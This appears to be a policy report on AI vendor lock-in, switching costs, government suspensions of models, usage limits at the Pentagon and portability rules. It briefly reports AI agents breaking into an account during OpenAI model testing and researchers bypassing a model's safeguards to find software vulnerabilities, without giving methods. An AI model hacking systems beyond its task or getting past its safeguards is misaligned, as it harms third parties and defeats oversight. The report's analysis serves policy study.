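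Customers reacted more visibly when a rule affected their own data. Сизов reports that Anthropic angered some of them by telling Fable 5 users that it had to keep their data for 30 days. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, blamed this rule and the model's price for its disappointing uptake. In its first month, Fable 5 made up only 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Price was probably the larger cause, since Fable 5 cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol.

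A customer has more reason to protect outsiders when its own agent could harm them. If the travel company's agent broke into a hotel's booking system, the hotel could sue the travel company. The National Law Review advises customers not to accept a cap on the vendor's liability to injured third parties that leaves the customer to pay the rest. This liability raises κ, so the travel company would monitor its agent more closely, but it gives the company no reason to examine how the developer tests its next model.

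Even a customer that cared about those tests would gain little by pressing for changes on its own. It would bear the whole cost of leaving but share the benefit of a safer developer with everyone else. Only a developer's few largest customers could expect to change its testing, and they would have to value other people's safety enough to risk their own access to its models.

The clearest changes at OpenAI that summer followed from other pressures. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had paused parts of its AI development for two weeks, its first such pause over safety. One reason was the break-in. The other was that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, had reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI's own policy committed it to pause at that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second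 account during model testing* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies also signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman was due to meet officials and members of Congress that week. Customers may have pressed OpenAI in private, but neither reason it gave for the pause concerned lost business.

Outsiders therefore depend mostly on regulators, courts and the developers themselves. The EU planned a law to make it easier for victims to prove fault in claims over AI, but withdrew it in October 2025, as Burnat and Davidson note. Its revised product liability rules cover software and don't require proof of fault. A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, which is hard without access to the developer's records.

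## Does lock-in make it easier to hold back or withdraw a dangerous model?

A developer that thinks a model is dangerous can delay its release or, if the model is already on sale, withdraw it. Either way, the developer loses business if customers move to a rival. Switching costs reduce that loss, so lock-in could give a cautious developer more time, even though it also weakens customers' pressure for safety. But lock-in also makes early customers more valuable, which is a reason to release sooner, and it makes a withdrawal more disruptive for firms that depend on the model.

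### How long customers will wait

Suppose a developer finds that its next model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and it wants a few more months to build safeguards. Meanwhile, a rival releases a model that would be worth $2,000 a month more to one of the developer's customers than the model it uses now. Moving would cost the customer $10,000. If the customer expects its own developer to catch up when the delay ends, it will wait as long as

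g × d < s

where g is the monthly gain from the rival's model, d is the length of the delay in months and s is the switching cost. Here the customer will wait up to five months. If moving cost only $1,000, it would leave over any delay longer than about two weeks.

This rule is a simplified illustration. Safety work rarely has a fixed end date, and a customer that can't tell how long a delay will last may assume the worst and leave immediately. Switching costs also vary between customers. If they were spread evenly between zero and $20,000, the developer would lose 30 per cent of its customers in a three-month delay, starting with those best able to move, such as software companies that test every new model.

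Many businesses also pay more than one developer already and can give their next project to whichever has the best model, so a developer that delays a release loses new work even if no customers leave.

### The race for new customers

New customers have no switching costs to stop them choosing a rival, and they are expensive to win back once they have built on its model. In theory, this makes sellers compete harder for customers who haven't chosen yet. AI developers can compete for them by releasing models sooner as well as by charging less.

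Whether lock-in makes a delay cheaper or more expensive depends partly on how fast the market is growing. Suppose the developer has 1,000 customers and earns $1,000 a month from each. If switching were free, they would all use the rival's model during the delay and come back afterwards, so each month of delay would cost the developer $1 million. With a switching cost of $10,000, they would all stay. But the developer would later have to offer a $10,000 discount to win over each newcomer who had chosen the rival. If 100 newcomers arrive each month, those discounts also come to $1 million for each month of delay. (The developer loses the newcomers' business during the delay in either case.)

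Lock-in therefore makes the delay cheaper only if

n/N < m/s

where n is the number of new customers each month, N is the number of existing customers and m is the monthly profit from each. In this example the threshold is growth of 10 per cent a month. Menlo Ventures' estimate that business spending on AI grew more than fivefold in a year works out at about 14 per cent a month, which is above it. Growth of 22 per cent a year, the rate implied by Ramp's October figures, is less than 2 per cent a month. On these numbers, lock-in would encourage developers to hurry today and to wait once the market matures. The comparison probably overstates the pressure to hurry today, because much of the growth comes from existing customers spending more.

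The threshold also varies between customers. The provider earns $8,000 a month from the travel company after the cost of serving it, and the company would lose $12,000 by leaving, so the threshold for customers like it is 67 per cent a month, far above any plausible growth rate. For someone who pays $20 a month and would lose $200 worth of stored memory, it is at most 10 per cent. Lock-in is therefore more likely to speed up the race for consumer assistants with long memories than the race for API customers with large bills.

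Nobody has shown that switching costs lead developers to release models sooner, and developers have other reasons to hurry. Being first may bring only a brief advantage in API sales, where frontier versions lose share quickly.

### The June 2026 suspension

Customers bear more of the cost when a developer withdraws a model they already use. The travel company would need eight engineer-days, or $8,000, to move its agent to another model from the same provider. If it also had to pay staff $1,000 a day to answer messages in the meantime, an overnight withdrawal would cost it $16,000. The same withdrawal would cost 10,000 similar companies $160 million, and a government would want good evidence of danger before imposing that cost. The developer might lose little, because locked-in customers would mostly switch to its older models.

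The US government forced such a withdrawal in June 2026. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted organisations doing defensive security work. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release but could not persuade it, an administration official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

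On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5, which had been available for only three days before the shutdown, returned the next day after 19 days offline.

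Anthropic's other models remained available throughout, and the suspension may have denied attackers very little. Anthropic's own tests found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order, so outsiders cannot fully check the government's side. In response to the episode, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

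#### What customers did

Developers who had been testing Fable 5 went back to GPT-5.5 or to Anthropic's older Opus models (The Next Web, 2026). At least one customer, Legion, sued the US government. Legion is an American company with Canadian software developers working from Canada, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint (The Next Web, 2026). Legion had reason to describe its losses strongly because it was seeking a court order, and it could still use Anthropic's other models.

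There is no sign that many customers left Anthropic altogether, and its share of Ramp's businesses rose slightly between June and August. The delay rule would predict this, since 19 days without a model worth an extra $2,000 a month costs a customer about $1,300. But few companies could have come to depend on a model in three days, so the episode is a poor guide to the effects of withdrawing one they have used for a year. Gartner also judged the immediate effect limited in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*. It advised affected customers to choose a replacement for each task according to the task's risk, and to expect some work to go back to people rather than to a weaker model.

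The longer-term effect may be to loosen customers' ties to the frontier providers. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank argued that businesses cannot rely on something that "could be switched off". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a research organisation, added that export controls encourage alternative suppliers and that the uncertainty gives open models a big advantage. In *The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026), an executive at Cohere, a Canadian competitor of Anthropic, similarly argued that customers should control their own off switch.

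If customers respond by preparing a fallback, the next withdrawal will do less harm. If they move to open-weight models that they run themselves, neither the developer nor the government can easily withdraw the model. A government that suspends models often, or for weak reasons, could therefore make later suspensions less effective.

### Usage limits and the Pentagon

A developer can also sell a model but ban certain uses of it. The ban changes a customer's behavior only if switching suppliers would be worse for the customer than obeying, or if every other suitable supplier has the same ban.

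In its dispute with the US Department of Defense, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A senior official complained that the forbidden categories had large grey areas and that Claude might block some applications unexpectedly (Axios 2026, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that the exceptions covered broad areas of use and did not affect operational decisions, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

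According to Fortune (2026), Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had authorised for classified work until early 2026, and one official described the department's leaders as alarmed at depending on a single supplier. This seemed to put Anthropic in a strong position. But on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security. No American company had received that label before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

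#### Seven months to replace Claude

Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) shows that the Pentagon repeatedly moved its deadline. The progress figures below come from officials quoted by Fortune (2026) and Vincent. The final date comes from a BBC report relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

| Date in 2026 | Deadline or progress |
|---|---|
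| 27 February | Hegseth allows six months, to 27 August |
| 6 March | A Pentagon memo allows 180 days, to 2 September |
| 2 April | A second memo restarts the 180 days, to 29 September |
| Mid-June | At least two-thirds of the Pentagon's AI work has moved |
| 10 September | About 90 per cent of the classified work has moved |
| 5 October | The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Staff had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could enter a classified system. Operators also had to learn how a new model tends to fail, according to Scientific American. Contractors may not know that a product they bought relies on Claude, because one company's software often contains another's. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that the March memo allowed exceptions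 for critical work with "no viable alternative".

Lock-in therefore kept Anthropic's limits in place at the Pentagon for perhaps seven more months, but it did not make the Pentagon accept them. The department was willing to pay to switch because it objected to any supplier restricting lawful military uses. It could also penalise Anthropic in ways an ordinary company could not. Hegseth first barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, then narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

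Since then, Anthropic's limits have protected people from the Pentagon's use of AI only if the Pentagon's new suppliers have similar limits. That became less likely on 5 June, when, according to Chatham House, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A developer that wants federal work now has a reason to drop such limits before negotiations begin.

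#### The court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and courts have so far ruled differently on the two designations. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

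The Washington majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a heavily restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Anthropic also appealed to reliability, but in support of restrictions, arguing that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. For a customer that depends on a model, the developer's power to restrict it is itself a risk, which grows as the customer becomes more dependent.

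The Pentagon responded by reducing its dependence on a single model. Emil Michael, the official in charge of its research and engineering, told reporters that this dependence had been a mistake whether or not there was a dispute. He also said that troops liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude, though he was defending the move and had reason to say so. With several suppliers, the Pentagon could much more quickly drop the next developer that refuses its terms.

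### Governments' power to restrict models

The June order worked quickly, but export controls are a poor way to withdraw a dangerous model. The order applied only to foreign nationals, so American attackers would have kept full access if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. Chatham House argues that restricting a model just before or after its release does not slow the development of the next one, and that frequent reversals confuse markets and allies. The EU, for instance, negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos 5, received an offer in early June and lost it days later.

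The US government has also used informal pressure. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its plan to go public, told investors that controls like those of June could return.

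Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3 per cent of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion. The maximum fine would be lower for now, because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, when Anthropic's revenue was much lower.

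Lock-in weakens the threat of a sales restriction more than the threat of a fine. A fine falls on the developer however dependent its customers are, but a restriction also hurts European companies that have built on the model, and the developer could cite their losses in arguing against it. The Commission can therefore threaten a restriction more convincingly if those companies can switch to another model within days.

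#### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. If every frontier developer stopped at the same limit, no rival could offer customers anything better, so g in the delay rule would be zero and customers would wait even if switching were free. Like lock-in, an agreement would let a cautious developer hold back a model without losing customers, but it wouldn't make those customers dependent. It would also remove much of the reward for arriving first.

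An agreement among the leading sellers not to improve their models beyond a certain point would work only if every developer able to pass that point joined, because a single outsider with a better model would give customers a reason to leave. The developers would also have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The agreement would also protect the leading sellers' positions, so competition authorities would probably want a say in it.

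### Few developers or many

Such agreements and inspections are easier with few developers. Suppose each developer able to build a dangerous model has a 90 per cent chance of holding it back. The chance that all of them do so is 73 per cent with three developers and 43 per cent with eight. The real odds are probably worse, because one release makes the others more likely to follow. A government also needs little effort to cut off access to a model that only one company controls. The June order was a single letter, and it ended access worldwide within about a day.

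But a government may find a few large developers harder to resist. President Trump's executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before release. Chatham House says the period was reportedly 90 days before companies lobbied to shorten it. The Pentagon, which had only one model for its classified work, needed seven months to stop using it.

Suspending a large developer could also overwhelm its rivals. Menlo Ventures puts Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs at 55 per cent. If regulators suspended all of Anthropic's models, the other providers would have to serve more than twice as much business as they do now, and computing power is already scarce. In a market of eight equal developers, the other seven would have to grow by only a seventh if one were suspended. Concentration makes it easier for regulators to reach every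 developer, but it makes suspending one more disruptive because customers have fewer alternatives.

A handful of developers of similar size would probably be safer than one dominant developer or many small ones, provided that customers could switch between them quickly. Regulators could inspect all of them and suspend any one without serious disruption. That advantage would disappear if open-weight models became as dangerous as the inspected ones, because people could keep using copies they had already downloaded.

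## What lowers switching costs, and does it work?

Regulators can suspend one developer without much disruption only if its customers can move quickly to another. The best evidence on rules that make moving easier comes from telephone markets, where regulators in many countries, each on a known date, removed one well-defined switching cost, the loss of a customer's phone number.

### Telephone numbers

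Until 1993, an American business that switched carriers for its toll-free line had to change its number, because the three digits after 800 identified the carrier. From 1 May 1993 it could keep the number. Viard examined 219 AT&T contracts with large businesses, filed between 1990 and 1994. Some included toll-free lines, while others covered only services that customers could always move without losing a number.

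Prices fell by 7.8 per cent on contracts with toll-free lines and did not change significantly on the others. They fell by 3.4 points after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telephone regulator, announced the change in 1991, and by a further 4.4 points after it took effect. Toll-free service made up about 31 per cent of the average contract, so the second fall implies a cut of roughly 14 per cent (4.4 ÷ 0.31) in the toll-free price itself. Prices fell more on larger contracts, probably because big users had been harder to win away.

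AT&T had to charge old and new customers the same price, much as AI providers do under a published API price. But toll-free traffic grew only about 17 per cent a year between 1985 and 1999. Sellers in a faster-growing market have more reason to keep prices low for newcomers, so Viard's result is a better guide to a mature AI market than to today's.

Results for mobile number portability vary more. *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices* (Lyons, 2010) compared 30 countries between 1999 and 2006. Prices fell only where regulators required carriers to transfer a number within five days, and the effect took about a year to appear. In Britain, transfers initially averaged 25 days, and only 12 per cent of households that switched carrier kept their number. When transfers took five days, 18 per cent of households and 80 per cent of businesses that switched kept theirs.

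The United States introduced mobile number portability in November 2003. Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu (2025) found in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* that list prices fell by 5.4 per cent, or about $130 over a two-year contract. Customers also moved to better networks. Verizon, which had the best service, and AT&T, which had the worst, cut prices by almost the same percentage, but Verizon gained 1.3 points of market share and AT&T lost 4.2. Every major market introduced portability at the same time, so the researchers had no unaffected comparison group like Viard's, and other events that winter may explain part of the fall in prices.

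Number portability lets mobile customers keep their phone numbers when they switch carriers. Park (2011) found in *The economic impact of wireless number portability* that it made the smallest American plans 19 cents a month cheaper and the largest $10.29 cheaper, so heavy users gained most. Cho, Ferreira and Telang (2013) found in *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare* that it lowered prices in the EU by at least 4.15 per cent.

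Lower switching costs can reduce prices without making a market less concentrated. Shi, Chiang and Rhee (2006), in *Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs*, found that letting mobile customers keep their numbers when they changed carriers cut prices in Hong Kong but may have helped the largest carriers. Calls within a network were cheaper, so customers who switched had a reason to join the biggest one.

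A phone number is easier to move than most of what ties an AI customer to its provider, because it works equally well on the new network. Notes written by one model may work badly with another. The closest AI equivalent to a phone number is the request format, which routers already translate. Number portability also lowered phone prices by much less than token prices have recently fallen for other reasons. Portability may help AI customers more by letting them move to a better or safer model, as it let Verizon's new customers move to a better network.

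### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act applies a similar idea to cloud services. Since 12 September 2025, customers have been able to end a contract with at most two months' notice, and the provider typically has 30 days to complete the move, according to a law firm's summary on PYMNTS. The provider can take up to seven months if 30 days is not technically feasible.

For now, EU rules let cloud providers charge customers what a switch costs the provider. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that from 12 January 2027 providers cannot charge for switching, including moving the data out. Customers will still pay for the service until they leave and for their own migration work. They may also have to pay the cost of regular data transfers between two clouds.

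This will save AI customers little. If the travel company kept 100,000 conversations of 50 kilobytes each, moving all 5 gigabytes at 9 cents a gigabyte would cost 45 cents. Penalties for ending a minimum commitment early can cost far more, and the Act's definition of switching charges excludes them.

#### Does the Act reach model APIs?

The EU Data Act covers "data processing services", which Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 Questions About the EU Data Act* describes as on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources that can expand and shrink. Rented servers clearly qualify. Gauci, a Maltese lawyer writing on the University of Oxford's law blog, argues that a model sold to businesses through a metered API is legally similar to a cloud service.

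The opposing argument is that the customer buys answers, not computing power. The German law firm Heuking (2026) discusses the same problem with online accounting software, which runs in the cloud but is bought for doing accounts. It considers the law unclear, and the European Commission accepts in its guidance that the Act doesn't cover every software service.

Draft guidance from the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), which supervises much of the Act there, could support either side. *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ACM thinks a customer must use the service precisely for its shared computing capacity. That might exclude the travel company, because it wants replies to its customers. But the ACM would also interpret unclear parts of the definition broadly, which might include it. A company that rents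 processors to run an open-weight model has the strongest case, and a ChatGPT subscriber probably has the weakest.

The switching rules also apply only between services of the same type, meaning the same main purpose, functions and service model, according to *Data processing services and provider switching*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A switch between two model APIs would probably qualify, but a move from a workplace agent to a bare API might not.

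Even if the Act covers APIs, it would change little for most API customers, who can already leave at short notice and keep their prompts and records in their own systems. They could request the data they put in and the answers they received, but not anything protected by the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. That probably excludes decrypted reasoning and the parameters of a fine-tuned model. The Act could help much more when an agent keeps a company's history on the provider's servers, if regulators classify such agents as data processing services.

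#### The first year

ACM's *Data Act Cloud* (2026) reports a survey of 420 Dutch business users from around the end of 2024, before the Act applied. Of these, 172 had tried to change cloud provider, and 52 of them (30 per cent) had failed. About half of those who succeeded said the old provider had made leaving difficult, though three in five found it easy to take their data. Of all respondents, 44 per cent had never heard of the Act. Only ten respondents worked for companies with more than 250 staff, so the survey is a poor guide to the biggest buyers of frontier AI.

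Switching was still rare a year after the Act took effect. In October 2026 the ACM reported that most Dutch energy suppliers wanted to depend less on the large cloud companies but few had moved, according to Analist.nl's *ACM*. Suppliers feared high costs and disruption, and many thought European alternatives lacked features they needed. Those that had moved at least partly to a European provider said they had gained on cost, features and flexibility, but suppliers with the easiest moves probably went first, so the others might not do as well. None of the obstacles reported is a transfer fee, which suggests that abolishing those fees in January will have a limited effect.

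The rules may also change. The Commission proposed amendments to the Data Act in November 2025, and cloud switching became one of the two main disputes over the Act, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). The proposal would exempt contracts signed by 12 September 2025 from most switching duties if the provider has largely adapted the service to one customer, or if the provider is smaller and the service is anything except basic infrastructure (Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*).

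Technical standards will take longer still. In February 2026, the European Commission published *Results of the study on interoperability of data processing services* to prepare the first batch. Software providers will have 12 months to adopt a standard after its publication. If the Commission published one in mid-2027, providers would have to follow it from mid-2028, by which time they will probably have retired most of today's models.

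### Competition authorities

Competition authorities have mostly acted on the companies that distribute AI. In July 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should fall under the Digital Markets Act (van der Beek, 2026, *Azure en AWS voorlopig onder DMA-toezicht*). Among other duties, that law requires "gatekeepers" to let users move their data. The CMA's October proposal on Microsoft's business software is more directly relevant to AI assistants because it concerns rivals' ability to compete with Copilot.

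Narayanan and Kapur argue that authorities have looked mainly at the lower layers of the industry and should also examine the products built on models. They want interoperability standards, portability requirements and disclosure of switching costs before lock-in grows. The history of toll-free numbers supports acting early. Viard notes that the technology for portability existed in 1987, but a court ruling that it belonged to AT&T delayed the resulting price cuts by six years. Agent memory may be harder to standardize early, however, because developers are still working out what it should contain, whereas the format of phone numbers was settled long before they became portable.

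Besanson proposes rules for how providers treat customers who stay. A provider would have to give rival applications the same quality of service as its own, and explain who may use its strongest models and why. These rules would protect a coding tool that cannot easily switch providers, but a regulator would have to measure speed and usage limits continually to enforce them.

### The right to take personal data

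Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right to receive, in a machine-readable format, the personal data they provided to a company. They can also ask the company to send it directly to another company where technically feasible. Few people seem to use this right. In its 2020 review of the law, the Commission concluded that the right's potential was still not fully used.

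One likely reason is that the law requires the old company to hand over the data but doesn't require a new one to accept it, and Google's chat-import tool doesn't work in the EU. The data also usually arrives as a single file, which is out of date as soon as the user has another conversation. With phone numbers, by contrast, regulators set a deadline and made both carriers take part.

European privacy regulators interpret the right to data portability as covering information that a service observes about someone, but not what it infers. A ChatGPT user can therefore request their old conversations, but perhaps not the assistant's note that they prefer blunt answers. In Goyal and Ray's experiments, the raw history was far more useful than notes for rebuilding an assistant's memory, so losing the notes matters less than losing the conversations would.

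### Contracts and second suppliers

Buyers can write some of these protections into their contracts. The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* includes clauses for cloud agreements. For a workplace agent, an exit clause would have to list the conversations, memory, instructions and logs that the provider must return, with a format and a deadline for each.

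The clause is of little use if nobody has tried the export. The trade magazine cloudmagazin (2026) recommends a trial migration of at least one critical system. It also suggests checking whether another program can read each system's exported data in an open format, without a special translation tool. Financial firms can reuse the results, since the evidence they collect for the Data Act also helps with the exit plans that DORA requires, according to A-Team Insight.

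#### Short terms

Short contracts keep a customer free to leave but usually cost it a discount. Suppose the travel company, which pays $15,000 a month, could get 10 per cent off by committing for three years. It would save $54,000. If it didn't commit, and a rival offered to do the work for 20 per cent less after t months, moving would save

$3,000 × (36 − t) − $12,000

where $12,000 is the net switching cost. This is more than $54,000 if the offer comes within the first 14 months. With prices falling as quickly as they did in 2026, the company would probably do better with the short contract.

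A regulator can also free customers from long contracts. When toll-free numbers became portable, the FCC let AT&T's customers cancel certain existing agreements, which ran for 3.7 years on average. AT&T renegotiated many of them in advance. Portability alone would have done little for a customer with two years left on a contract, and the same would be true of an AI customer with a multi-year minimum spending commitment.

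#### Keeping a second supplier ready

Four Dutch regulators, including the central bank, advise organisations to keep European fallbacks for data and critical software (ACM, AFM, AP and DNB's *Digitale autonomie*). To have a working fallback, an organisation has to do more than open an account. It has to adapt its harness and prompts, run the tests, and repeat the work when either model changes.

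Adapting the travel company's agent to a rival's model would take 20 engineer-days, or $20,000. If the adaptation stayed usable for two years and needed two days of upkeep each quarter, it would cost $18,000 a year. In the earlier bargaining example, lock-in let the provider charge $500 a month more, so a working alternative might save the company $6,000 a year. The remaining $12,000 would have to be justified as insurance against losing the current model. An overnight withdrawal of that model would cost the company $16,000, so the fallback is worth having only if the chance of a withdrawal is above 75 per cent a year.

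If each day without the agent cost $10,000 instead of $1,000, the same withdrawal would cost $88,000 and the threshold would fall to about 14 per cent. A full second supplier therefore makes sense mainly for companies that lose a lot when their agent stops. A cheaper option for smaller firms is to keep their own tests and run a rival's model through them every few months.

### Migration by AI agents

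AI agents can now do much of the programming needed to switch providers. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun, so it had a reason to publicise the result. GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

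Both projects replaced the code but kept the program's behavior the same, so engineers could check the new version against the old one. When a customer switches models, the behavior changes too, and because there is no single correct reply to an angry traveller, staff have to read the new model's answers and decide whether they are good enough.

If agents did 90 per cent of the programming but the work on prompts and tests stayed the same, the travel company's estimates would change as follows, in engineer-days.

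| Work | To a rival's model, before | To a rival's model, with agents | To the successor, before | To the successor, with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request format and tools | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Prompts | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Tests and review of failures | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Caching | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harness | 8 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 20 | 10.1 | 8 | 4.4 |

The net cost of leaving would fall from 12 days of work to 5.7, or about $5,700. If it saved $3,000 a month, the company would recover this in about two months instead of four. Almost all the remaining work is judging quality. Agents can do some of that too, by drafting new prompts and grading answers, but the company would still need people to check the grades.

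Faster programming helps the European bank much less. The bank spends the 15 extra days that a new supplier requires on checking security and contracts, and coding agents don't shorten a supervisor's questioning. They also can't recover memory that the old provider won't export.

### Objections

Portability creates security risks. A memory export can put years of private conversations in a single file, which a thief with a few minutes' access to the account could take. Phone companies have had a similar problem with criminals who transferred victims' numbers to their own phones to receive banks' security codes, and in 2023 the FCC tightened the identity checks that carriers must make. More checks usually mean slower transfers, and Lyons found no price benefit from slow transfers. Direct transfers between providers, after one strong identity check, would avoid leaving a file on the user's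 computer, but they would still pass on what users had told the assistant about other people, who never agreed to the move.

Easier switching could also discourage providers from investing in their customers. A provider that spends $50,000 adapting an agent to a company and earns $3,000 a month from it needs 17 months to recover the money, and a customer that can leave with two months' notice might go before then. The provider could protect its investment without keeping the customer indefinitely by charging for the set-up separately or asking for a termination fee that shrinks each month. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that portability rewards investment in quality, since the best network gained customers, but their data end seven months after the change, which is too soon to show what carriers went on to build.

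Finally, rules and standards can help the companies they are meant to restrain. A $2 million compliance project is trivial for Anthropic, with $17 billion of revenue in a quarter, but would take a tenth of the annual revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million a year. *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (Supramundane Agency, 2026) argues that unclear rules have a similar effect, because incumbents can treat uncertainty as a cost of doing business. The proposed exemption for smaller cloud providers would reduce this burden but would give their customers weaker rights to leave.

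Large companies also tend to write the standards. OpenAI's format became the common one for simple requests, so rivals had to copy it. The letter on common standards that OpenAI and Microsoft signed lets each provider keep memory to itself.
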